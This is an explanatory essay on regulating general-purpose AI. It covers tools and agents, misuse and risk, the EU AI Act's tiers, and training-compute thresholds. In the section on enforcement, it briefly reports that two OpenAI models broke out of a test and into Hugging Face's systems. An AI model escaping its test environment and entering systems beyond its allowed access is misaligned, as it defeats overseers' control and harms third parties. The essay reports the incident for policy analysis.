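# Regulating general-purpose AI as a tool: abuse prevention, public protection and capability thresholds

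## Tools, agents and the points where a rule can apply

General-purpose AI is software that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer, whereas older AI programs usually did one specialised job. The same program can help a shopkeeper write to a supplier or a fraudster write to a pensioner. One approach to regulation therefore treats it as a tool that people can use well or badly. Its rules target harmful use and are strictest where the harm could be greatest. The reach of these rules depends on what they regulate, how much the software does without a person, and who has to comply.

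### Models, systems and agents

An AI model is a trained program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. An AI system is the product people use, which combines one or more models with an interface, instructions and connected software. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and links to other applications. The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, makes the same distinction. The European Commission explains in its guidance on the Act that a model becomes part of a system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface.

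The same model can be used in three different products. In the first, an office worker asks how to complain about a late delivery, and the model answers. In the second, the worker asks the model to write the complaint, and it drafts an email that the worker reads, corrects and sends. In the third, the worker connects the model to the company mailbox and tells it to sort out the late deliveries. The model then reads the correspondence, picks the suppliers to write to, sends the emails and answers the replies. The products differ in the software around the model and in the permissions the worker has given it.

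The first two products are tools. A tool is an AI system that acts only as a person directs, step by step, so that the person answers for the result. The third is an agent, an AI system that carries out many-step tasks and takes actions with little human direction. (Engineers also call the mailbox connection a "tool", which is a different use of the word.)

The difference between a tool and an agent is a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers define and test agents, reproduces an OECD scale with four levels of freedom to act. At the first level, the system recommends and a human decides whether to act. At the second, it proposes an action and waits for approval. At the third, it acts unless a human steps in, and at the fourth, it acts with no human involved. A drafting product with a "send" button is at the second level. The mailbox agent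 is at the third if the worker gets a minute to cancel each message, and at the fourth if not, so a developer can move a product up the scale by changing a setting.

Lassiter and Bent also report other researchers' argument that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability, meaning how well the system performs on tests. The two are not fully separate, since a weak model makes a useless agent. But regulators cannot tell from a model's test scores whether the finished product will wait for a person's approval.

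There is no agreed definition of "agent". Lassiter and Bent note that OpenAI's definition emphasizes that the system accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic's emphasizes that the model directs its own process. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) requires an agent to plan, adapt over several uncertain steps, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. EU law does not define the term, and the European Commission considers a definition unnecessary because the AI Act's definitions of a system and of a general-purpose model are wide enough to include agents. This brings agents under the Act but leaves open who is responsible for an email that no person wrote, read or approved.

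### Misuse and risk

Misuse, or abuse, is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. A fraudster who has the drafting product write fake invoices is misusing it. An agent that mistakenly sends one supplier's confidential prices to another is a case of malfunction, not misuse. The AI Act's term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is broader and covers any predictable use outside the intended purpose, including careless use.

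*Article 3* of the Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. Suppose fraudsters use an email-writing service for small scams, and 20,000 victims a year lose €500 each. Suppose a chemistry assistant has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of helping someone carry out an attack that costs €10 billion. The expected harm is €10 million a year in both cases.

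The two still call for different rules, because regulators can learn from experience with frequent small harms but have to base rules against rare catastrophes on estimates made in advance. The police can count scam victims, so a regulator who tightens the rules can see fairly soon whether the number falls. The chemistry assistant has a 99 per cent chance of going a decade without an attack, so a clean record would not show whether a rule was working. Even if the true yearly chance of an attack were one in a hundred, which would make the expected harm ten times as large, the ten-year record would still most likely be clean. A mass poisoning also cannot be undone, whereas a bank can refund a scam victim's €500.

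A rule is risk-based when its duties grow with the likelihood and severity of harm. The AI Act's rules for AI systems follow this pattern, with levels from banned practices down to uses with no duties. Older industries set numerical limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of killing a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Where deaths are at stake, regulators tend to set several limits, each pairing a severity with a likelihood, and seldom rely on a single figure that multiplies the two.

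### Six points where a rule can apply

Suppose a fraudster uses a travel company's email assistant, which runs on another firm's model, to send fake invoices to a hospital. A lawmaker who wants to prevent this can act at six points.

- The user knows what the message is for and decides whether to send it.
- The deployer, here the travel company, sees its own customers' accounts and can suspend one, but it usually cannot alter the model.
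- The provider, which develops a model or system and puts it on the market, can spot patterns across all the customers it serves online, and can retrain the model, filter what it produces or vet who gets access.
- The model shows testers what it is able to do, and its developers can remove abilities or train it to refuse requests, but nothing in it reveals who will use it or why.
- The distributor, such as an app store or a website that hosts downloadable models, sees what it offers and can withdraw it, though copies that people have already downloaded stay in circulation.
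- The target, here the hospital, sees the attack arrive and can check the invoice before paying, whatever software the attacker used.

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between providers and deployers of AI systems. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a set of questions and answers, gives the developer of CV-screening software as an example of a provider and a bank that screens applicants with it as an example of a deployer. Somebody who uses AI for a private, non-professional purpose is not a deployer under the Act, so the deployer's duties do not apply to a teenager who makes fake pictures of a classmate at home. A company can also have several roles at once. If the travel company builds the email assistant itself on the other firm's model and markets it under its own name, it becomes the provider of that system, while the other firm remains the provider of the model.

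Open-weight models remove some of these options. Anyone can download the trained parameters, run the model on their own machine and modify it. The provider cannot see how these copies are used or suspend the people using them. That leaves the user, the sites that host copies and the target as points where a rule can apply. In their safety report, Bengio and colleagues extend the list beyond AI to controls on the reagents needed for a biological attack.

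The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) concludes that responsibility for agents is spread across developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects, and that none of them can ensure safety alone. Staff of the large AI developers contributed to the paper, and shared responsibility is a comfortable conclusion for them. The description is hard to dispute, but it leaves open the main question for legislation, which is who pays when something goes wrong.

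### Three kinds of threshold

A rule that applies only to some AI needs a threshold, and lawmakers and companies have set thresholds in three different units. Koessler and colleagues distinguish them as follows.

| Threshold | What it measures | Example | Best use, according to Koessler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | The calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP) | Duties begin above a set number of FLOP | A first filter, to pick models for closer scrutiny |
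| Capability threshold | What a model can do in tests | The model can give usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon | The main trigger for extra safeguards |
| Risk threshold | The likelihood and severity of harm | The chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage rises by more than a set number of percentage points | The ideal standard, but for now mainly a guide for setting capability thresholds |

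Units that are easier to measure are further from the harm. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts. More compute has generally produced more capable models, so it gives some indication of capability, but *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that better data or a better design can raise capability with no extra compute. Capability is closer to the harm, and testers can examine it directly, but risk also depends on how many people want to do harm, whether they can get hold of the model and how well society has prepared. For example, a model that writes flawless fake invoices does little damage if banks hold and verify every first payment to a new account, but a great deal if they do not.

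Risk thresholds address harm directly, but nobody can yet estimate AI risk reliably. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using them to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides what likelihood of a given harm is acceptable. It then maps how a model's abilities could lead to that harm and estimates the level of ability at which the risk would pass the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and routine decisions rely on testing the model against it. The method usefully makes the reasoning explicit, but a bad initial estimate carries through to the final threshold, and companies have a reason to underestimate the risk. It also helps to check how a company's policy defines its thresholds, since OpenAI's 2023 safety policy used the name "risk thresholds" for limits it had defined by capability.

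### How general-purpose models strained a law about uses

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, set strict requirements for high-risk ones and asked for openness about some others. The Commission expected no more than 5 to 15 per cent of applications to be high-risk. The scheme depends on a system's "intended purpose", which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. This works well for CV-screening software, because its purpose is clear and the duties follow from it. But a model that answers questions, writes code and drafts emails has no single purpose to classify. Its developer cannot list the uses that other firms will find for it, and those firms cannot look inside the model to check what they are building on.

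*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the December 2023 political deal, traces how lawmakers changed their approach. The 2021 text required little of suppliers of pre-trained models beyond cooperating with the companies that built on them. In negotiations among member states, the Slovenian presidency explicitly excluded general-purpose AI, and the French presidency then included it where it served high-risk uses. The governments settled their joint position on 6 December 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT. Under that position, a model's provider could have avoided the duties by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. The European Parliament, which settled its position later and had seen ChatGPT spread, voted in June 2023 to require model developers themselves to identify and reduce foreseeable risks.

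The final Act, published in July 2024, includes both designs. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, describes the law as regulating AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The Act generally requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, but exempts free and open-source models unless they are among the most capable. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act identifies in part by their training compute, must also assess and reduce "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to models at that level. (The *International AI Safety Report* instead uses the phrase for the effects of widespread AI use on society.) The chapter on models was a late addition, but it has applied since August 2025, ahead of the rules for high-risk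 uses that were the Act's original core. A 2026 amendment postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

Whether this broke with the risk-based approach is disputed. The analysis of the 2023 deal argues that it did not, because a risk present in every product built on a model is still a risk, even if it isn't confined to any single use. That seems right but incomplete. The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises whenever the leading models improve. The definition also leaves out dangers that smaller models share, a concern raised in the same analysis, and for those the Act has to rely on its rules about uses.

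### Four views and three questions

There are four competing views on what should come next. The first is to regulate uses, by placing duties on the people and businesses that apply AI in harmful or sensitive ways. The second is to use training compute to identify the few models that developers must test and secure. The third, entity-based regulation, is to place duties on large AI companies because of their size or activities, regardless of which models they build. The fourth is to legally permit only what the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, calls Tool AI, meaning systems that people can control with a degree of assurance matched to the risk.

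Their supporters disagree about where anyone can stop the abuse of individuals, such as fraud or fake sexual images, when the software may be small, cheap and already on the abuser's computer. They also disagree about who should have access to capabilities that help both defenders and attackers, who should do the checking, and whether a threshold set at today's capabilities will still be useful once ordinary models have passed it.

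## The case for regulating uses and users

The case for regulating uses starts from the way the law treats other tools. If a man attacks his neighbour with a hammer, the police arrest him, but "lawmakers don't create a separate legal regime to dictate how hammers are made", as Matt Perault writes in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025). Perault was writing for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, and he argues in part that start-ups cannot afford the lawyers that rules on model-building would require. The rest of his case does not depend on who would gain financially. Fraud, civil rights violations and sharing intimate pictures without consent are already unlawful, with no exception for people who use AI, so new paperwork for engineers would not change an offender's legal position. Perault would rather spend money on enforcement, such as by training prosecutors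 to build cases that involve AI.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who runs the company Answer.AI, had made a more technical version of the argument eighteen months earlier in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that a model is a mathematical function that turns numbers into other numbers, and that it can do nothing until somebody connects it to a system that acts. He also argued that a model is general-purpose, like a computer or a pen, and that no computer maker can guarantee that a customer will never email a blackmail threat. When someone misuses such a tool, he wrote, "the tool-maker doesn't get in trouble".

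Howard then argues that if a law demanded the guarantee anyway, a developer could comply only by keeping the model to itself and giving the public a narrow, supervised service. Its staff and anyone who stole a copy would still have the full model, and anyone who could raise the roughly $100 million that Howard thought training would cost could build another. If AI becomes as powerful as advocates of strict rules expect, the law would leave a few companies, governments and thieves with a power that nobody else could check. This is a strong argument against a duty to guarantee safety, but a weaker one against a duty to take care. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks, and a company can do that and still release its model.

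There is also a practical reason to look to the user, and I would put more weight on it than on the hammer.

Whether a use of AI is wrong often depends on facts that never reach the model. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, gives the example of the US Federal Trade Commission, which banned fake reviews without restricting the makers of models. The article doubts that any training could teach a model to refuse only spammers, because a request for help with a blender review reads the same whether it comes from a buyer or a spammer, though the user knows whether he bought the blender. The argument is weaker for requests that few people have a lawful reason to make, such as how to culture a dangerous virus.

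### Punishing conduct and regulating uses in advance

Supporters of this view disagree about when the law should step in. Some would only punish unlawful conduct after the fact, while others would impose duties on risky uses before anyone is harmed. The policy analyst Dean Ball distinguished the two approaches in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*. In OpenAI's launch demonstration, GPT-4o guessed a researcher's mood from his phone's camera. The AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, so the same feature could break the law in a European office. Ball objected that a person may lawfully read a colleague's face and saw no obvious reason to forbid ChatGPT from doing the same. Under the conduct rules he prefers, fraud is illegal whatever technology is used, and legislators change the law only where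 it is too burdensome or misses a new crime.

His example also shows a weakness in conduct rules. A manager who notices that a clerk looks unhappy does something different from a firm whose cameras score every clerk's face all day, even if each reading is identical. Ball has since made a related point. *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (Stout, 2026) reports that he told the podcast EconTalk that legal categories such as "surveillance" increasingly fail to match what AI can do with data that anyone can buy, because it supplies "millions and tens of millions of analysts". Society may find an activity intolerable at that scale even though it tolerated the same activity when it took up a person's time, and prosecutors then have no existing offence to charge.

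Howard would leave most misuse to liability, but he also supports the AI Act's regulation of high-risk applications. He would require anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it, and some connections would need safety checks and audits beforehand. Such advance rules are not new in the United States. In *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, Selbst and Venkatasubramanian (2025) note that regulators had applied sector rules to predictive software in employment, credit, housing and public benefits for years before ChatGPT.

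### One chatbot under the AI Act

The AI Act is the most developed scheme of duties that apply before harm occurs. It sorts uses into tiers, from banned to unregulated, and a single chatbot can fall into any of them depending on how it is used.

| What the chatbot does | Status under the AI Act | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans a holiday or chats about football | Transparency duties only | The provider makes clear that the user is talking to AI | 2 August 2026 |
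| Improves a CV at the job applicant's request | Not high-risk, because the employer has no part in it | As for casual use | 2 August 2026 |
| Schedules an employer's interviews | Exempt from the high-risk duties as a narrow procedural task | The provider records why the exemption applies | 2 December 2027 |
| Scores applicants and ranks them for interview | High-risk | The full high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 |
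| Acts as a safety component in a medical device that needs outside assessment | High-risk | The full high-risk duties, alongside medical-device law | 2 August 2028 |
| Infers employees' emotions from their faces | Prohibited, except for medical or safety reasons | Nobody may sell or use it for this purpose | 2 February 2025 |

In its hiring examples, the European Commission treats a ranking tool as high-risk even where recruiters can review and override every recommendation, because its scores are a primary input to their decision. The classification depends on the tool's effect on the applicant, so a product that only makes recommendations can still carry the heaviest duties.

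The rules are less clear when an employer pastes 200 CVs into a general chatbot and asks for the best ten. The chatbot's provider may never have meant it for hiring. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines in effect presume that a broadly marketed system is intended for high-risk uses unless the provider takes clear and consistent steps to exclude them. A line in the terms of service may not be enough. *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), adds that foreseeable misuse is not automatically part of a system's intended purpose. A provider that rules out hiring in its advertising, contracts and instructions therefore has a defence if a customer uses the system for hiring anyway.

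Responsibility can then pass to the employer. Validaitor, an AI compliance vendor, gives the example of a customer that turns a general document-analysis tool into a candidate-ranking system and may become the provider of that system. A provider's duties are much stricter than a deployer's. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 22* lists data governance, technical documentation, human oversight and accuracy among them. A firm with a dozen staff would struggle to meet these duties for a model that somebody else trained. The rule's most useful effect may be that it gives such a firm good reason to buy a product built for hiring.

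Medical advice reaches the Act's high-risk tier by a different route, when the AI serves as a safety component of a product that existing law requires an outside body to assess. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, narrowed safety functions to those that prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software that only assists the user or adds convenience no longer qualifies. A chatbot meant to prevent an insulin pump overdose would be in the tier, but one that explains the pump's menus normally would not. A general assistant not designed or sold for medical use is subject only to disclosure rules when someone asks it about chest pain, although a wrong answer could do just as much damage.

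American law has a similar gap. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* praises HIPAA, the health privacy law, as an old statute that already governs how AI tools handle patient data. But HIPAA applies to hospitals, insurers and their contractors, and generally does not protect people who type their symptoms into a consumer chatbot.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. Lawmakers had set August 2026 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and August 2027 for AI in regulated products, then postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. Their main reasons were that the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise companies were both late. The law presumes that a company following the standards complies. The Commission requested them in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that deadline and a second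 one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but she sees little gain in the delay. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes more cosmetic than real and concludes that they only bought Brussels more time. The duties on general-purpose models kept their original date (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*), which is a problem for the view that use rules are simpler. This is partly because the Commission gave model providers a voluntary code of practice instead of waiting for standards. Still, use rules require someone to work out what adequate accuracy or oversight means separately for recruitment, medicine and every other listed field.

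### Who answers for what a user does

In the United States, the Trump administration has favoured conduct rules. The White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress published in March, opposes creating a new federal body to write AI rules. Existing regulators would oversee AI in their own sectors, with help from industry-led standards. States would keep their general laws against fraud and harm to consumers and children, and could enforce them against both developers and users. States could not regulate AI development, unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it, or penalise a developer for a third party's unlawful conduct involving its model.

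The ban on penalising developers takes one side in a dispute that peaked in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill. *Blenders Versus Bombs*, an open letter against the bill, warned that the bill might make a developer liable if someone used its model to cause, for example, $500 million in damage, which no developer can rule out. *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (Howard, 2024) argued that with such liability, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to make general-purpose tools. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

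Some opponents of SB 1047 still wanted developers to bear some responsibility. *Politicians can't change math* (2024), published by Howard's company, accepts that lawmakers could hold developers responsible for what others do with their unmodified models. It also points out that most big companies release systems such as ChatGPT but not the underlying models, so lawmakers can regulate those systems without blocking open-source work. Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, likewise recommends regulating systems rather than models.

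The hammer comparison fails for hosted chatbots because a toolmaker has no control over a hammer after selling it, while a company that hosts a chatbot runs every request on its own computers, can keep records, and can close the account of a customer who asks for 10,000 fake invoices. It would be odd to hold the company responsible for a crime it had no means of detecting, or to excuse it for one that its staff had noticed and ignored. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* sensibly suggests that a rule works better the more precisely it identifies the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. That actor will often be the provider when the service is hosted, but seldom when the model is open-weight and has been modified. EU lawmakers took a middle course in their new ban on sexual-image tools, under which the provider of a general system is in breach only if it lacks reasonable safeguards.

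The White House framework leaves this middle ground unclear. Suppose a state sues a developer under its ordinary consumer law for selling a chatbot with no protection against fraud. The framework allows states to enforce general laws, but it forbids them from penalising developers for what fraudsters did, and this suit may do both. Congress would have to decide which principle prevails. If it barred such suits without creating a federal duty to replace the state one, victims could recover only from the fraudster.

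### Judging what AI does over what it can do

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, extends the argument about users to the AI systems themselves. In *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026), he observes that everyone is capable of crime, but no state locks everyone up as a precaution. He writes that "we regulate the act, assign liability for the harm" and build institutions for continuing oversight.

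His practical point is that a test of an agent before release would have to anticipate every harmful task users might set, every tool the agent might use and every setting in which it might work, which nobody can do. A laboratory that tests an email agent in March cannot know how it will behave with a payment tool that another company launches in June.

Stoica would therefore centre regulation on continuous, independent assessment of systems in use, and keep pre-release testing as a baseline. He would target only demonstrable harms, on the principle that whatever is illegal for a human stays illegal when AI does it. Duties would grow with a system's impact, autonomy and exposure. Companies that monitor in good faith, disclose incidents and fix them quickly would get legal protection.

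He has a stake in the outcome, as co-founder and executive chairman of Databricks, Anyscale and Arena. Arena publishes rankings of AI models based on users' comparisons, which is similar to the continuous assessment he recommends. His point about agents holds regardless, since no test can cover a tool that does not exist yet. The comparison with people is weaker. A dishonest clerk can cheat only so many customers before someone notices, while a flaw in a widely used model is present in every copy at once. Nobody is there to observe an open-weight model running on a private laptop. Observation also can't warn of a disaster that might happen once in a century, because there is no behaviour to observe until it is too late.

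### When punishment comes too late

Punishment deters only if offenders expect to face it. Suppose a fraudster takes €500 from each victim and has a one-in-2,000 chance of being punished for each fraud. A fraudster who weighs gains against losses will stop only if the penalty is worth more than €1 million per victim, which no court imposes. A fraudster abroad may face no risk of punishment. AI makes each attempt cheaper without making arrest more likely. Punishment is even less adequate for a mass poisoning, because the poisoner may be dead or penniless and no sentence can undo the harm.

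The 2023 white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Howard's essay set out to answer, made a related objection. It argued that a model's abilities are hard to predict without intensive testing, and that sector-specific rules would probably miss some of the gravest risks. Many of its authors were connected to OpenAI or Google. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) shares the concern about missed risks and applies it to rules on models as well.

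Howard replied that an unused model harms nobody, so the law should secure the things an attacker would need, such as benchtop DNA printers if they could help someone make a pathogen. He admits this would be a big job, but considers it smaller and less invasive than policing all the world's computers. He also expects AI to help defenders find the weak points, since an AI that can exploit a vulnerable laboratory can also identify it. This is a good answer where the attacker must pass through a few physical bottlenecks, but it is less reassuring for software, where the vulnerable equipment sits in millions of homes and offices and finding a flaw does not repair it.

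Kristian Stout, who also opposes general oversight of AI systems, suggests that providers watch for unusual patterns of use and that lawmakers at least consider identity checks for the most sensitive capabilities, similar to those banks run on new customers. Otherwise he wants clear rules against specific misuse and wide access to AI for defence. Monitoring and identity checks are more practical than waiting for a crime, but they shift part of the burden from the user to the provider and work only while the provider controls access.

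### Uses nobody can list, and rules that reach everywhere

Advance duties raise a further difficulty, because someone has to name the uses they cover. In testimony reproduced by openparliament.ca, Jérémie Harris, co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, told a committee of Canada's parliament that nobody can count the ways people will use a system like ChatGPT, which might include health care, space exploration and software engineering. He said that regulating one application after another would be a losing game of "whac-a-mole" for the most extreme risks, because those risks come from the model itself. He still wanted legislation on applications to address other risks, and called regulating models and regulating applications "deeply complementary".

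Conduct rules largely avoid this difficulty, since a law against fraud doesn't have to list the ways to commit it. The AI Act, however, relies on a list of high-risk uses. European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose system falls outside the high-risk category for influencing elections if it has sufficient safeguards against that use. The provider can therefore avoid high-risk duties by changing how the chatbot responds. This may well protect voters, but it means the rule governs the product's design as much as anyone's use of it.

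Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued in a list of 95 theses on AI that regulating by "use" or "risk" often covers far more of the economy than regulating a specific technology, even though it sounds friendly to markets. He cited the AI Act as an example. Zvi Mowshowitz went further in his review of the list, *I Got 95 Theses But a Glitch Ain't One*, writing that regulators would have to check everyone's use of everything and that the natural end point is universal surveillance. By contrast, he wrote, a laboratory can comply on its own with a rule on the technology and leave its customers free.

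Ball called this a serious misunderstanding because it treats conduct rules as use rules. Laws against theft already cover the whole economy without an inspector in every shop. A commenter on the Hyperdimensional article, who defends the thesis as their own, accepts that conduct rules are better than the European approach. The commenter adds that these rules are still broader than singling out a few leading laboratories by the computing power they use, and that Ball gave no argument against doing so.

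The reply is right that rules on uses reach widely. The Commission's hiring examples include eye tests for pilots, job advertisements on social media and a website that ranks self-employed tradespeople, and each covers businesses that have never trained a model. Mowshowitz's prediction of universal surveillance is less convincing, because American regulators have long applied rules to lending and hiring software without it. The breadth also serves a purpose, because an employer's ranking software can mark down disabled applicants whatever the size of the model it runs on, and a developer's safety test would not show how that employer had set up the software.

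## The case for selecting models by training compute

A rule on using AI in hiring, for example, applies to every business that ranks job applicants with software, however small the model. A law can instead place duties on the few developers with the most powerful models, but regulators then need a way to identify those models. The EU relies mainly on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. Training compute does not directly measure what lawmakers care about, which is what the model can do and what harm may follow.

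### How the EU picks out models

The AI Act's first test is whether a model is general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can produce text or speech, or make images or video from a written request. A program that can only play chess does not qualify, however much compute went into it. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Open-source providers generally have to do only the last two.

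Providers of a smaller group of models have heavier duties on systemic risk. Article 51 of the Act, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, covers any model with "high impact capabilities" and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the first figure. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will. Because developers reserve their chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run starts, which means the notice can arrive before there is a model to test.

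A provider may argue that its model does not belong in the group, but it has to supply evidence, such as scores on standard tests or forecasts of them. The Commission then compares the model with the most advanced ones at that time, and the duties apply while it decides. It will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a powerful model safe, because the Act requires those safeguards anyway. This seems right, since someone who steals the model may be able to remove them.

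The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if it judges the model to be as capable as the leading ones, or to have as much impact. It can do so on its own initiative or in response to an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what providers in the group owe on top of the ordinary duties:

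- They evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it misbehave.
- They assess and reduce systemic risks.
- They track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
- They protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

A provider can show that it complies with the law by following the voluntary code of practice. A provider that doesn't follow the code has to explain how its measures meet the law, and can expect more questions.

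These duties have applied since August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

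The staff is small for such powers. The evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Regulators can use a compute threshold to identify which companies to watch, but they still need staff to watch them.

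### Estimating a model's training compute

For language models, developers usually estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. Predicting each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

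Meta reports that it trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the EU threshold. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development, gives the same figure and puts Meta's smaller Llama 3 70B just under the threshold.

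A developer can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that rate, about 1,000 A100s would take a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, and they would take longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

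The Commission accepts compute estimates that are accurate to within 30 per cent. An error of that size would not change whether the presumption applies to Llama 3.1 405B, but it could for a model near the threshold. Inflection AI, for example, reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its Inflection-2 model, and the presumption applies only above 10²⁵.

Deciding which compute to count is harder than doing the multiplication. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and generating artificial training data that the developer keeps private. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and artificial data that anyone can download.

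### When somebody else modifies the model

Thousands of companies adapt models that others have trained, and the Act does not specify when such a company becomes a provider. Under the Commission's one-third rule, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

A software company that trains Llama 3.1 405B further on legal documents would become a provider only if that training used more than roughly 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is more than Epoch AI's estimate for the entire training of the French model Mistral Large. If the company neither knows nor can estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a systemic-risk model. A company that exceeds the cutoff with a systemic-risk model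 takes on the full set of duties, while for other models its duties cover only its own changes.

The Commission chose a fraction because training a large model on the same material takes more compute than training a small one, so a fixed number would favour people who modify small models. It concedes that few modifications currently qualify. That protects small firms, but the rule measures the amount of retraining, which can differ greatly from how much the model changed. Heim and Koessler report that fine-tuning usually takes about 1 per cent of the compute of the main training run. They also cite estimates that fine-tuning and other improvements made after that run can raise a model's abilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A typical fine-tune would use less than a thirtieth of the compute needed to trigger the rule, even if it trained the model to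 comply with requests that it used to refuse.

The guidelines describe the fraction as an indication, while the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. However, the Commission's FAQ presents the fraction as the rule, and most companies will probably read it that way.

### Why supporters prefer compute

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best first filter available. Test results indicate danger more directly, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and the number of users becomes known only after release. Developers can easily calculate training compute at the planning stage. A compute threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer that cuts compute to stay below it will generally end up with a weaker model.

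Training costs rise with compute, so a high threshold also spares small developers. Epoch AI estimates that training Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Anthropic's comments suggest it cost a few tens of millions of dollars. At that rate, training a model at the EU threshold would cost roughly $10 million. A university department or a start-up with a dozen staff is unlikely to cross it by accident. But the protection weakens as chips get cheaper, and Epoch AI's list of models above the threshold already includes some from young companies such as Mistral and Inflection AI.

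*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reaches much the same conclusion. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Lennart Heim co-wrote both papers. Jaime Sevilla, who also co-wrote the 2025 study, co-founded Epoch AI, which supplies much of the data.

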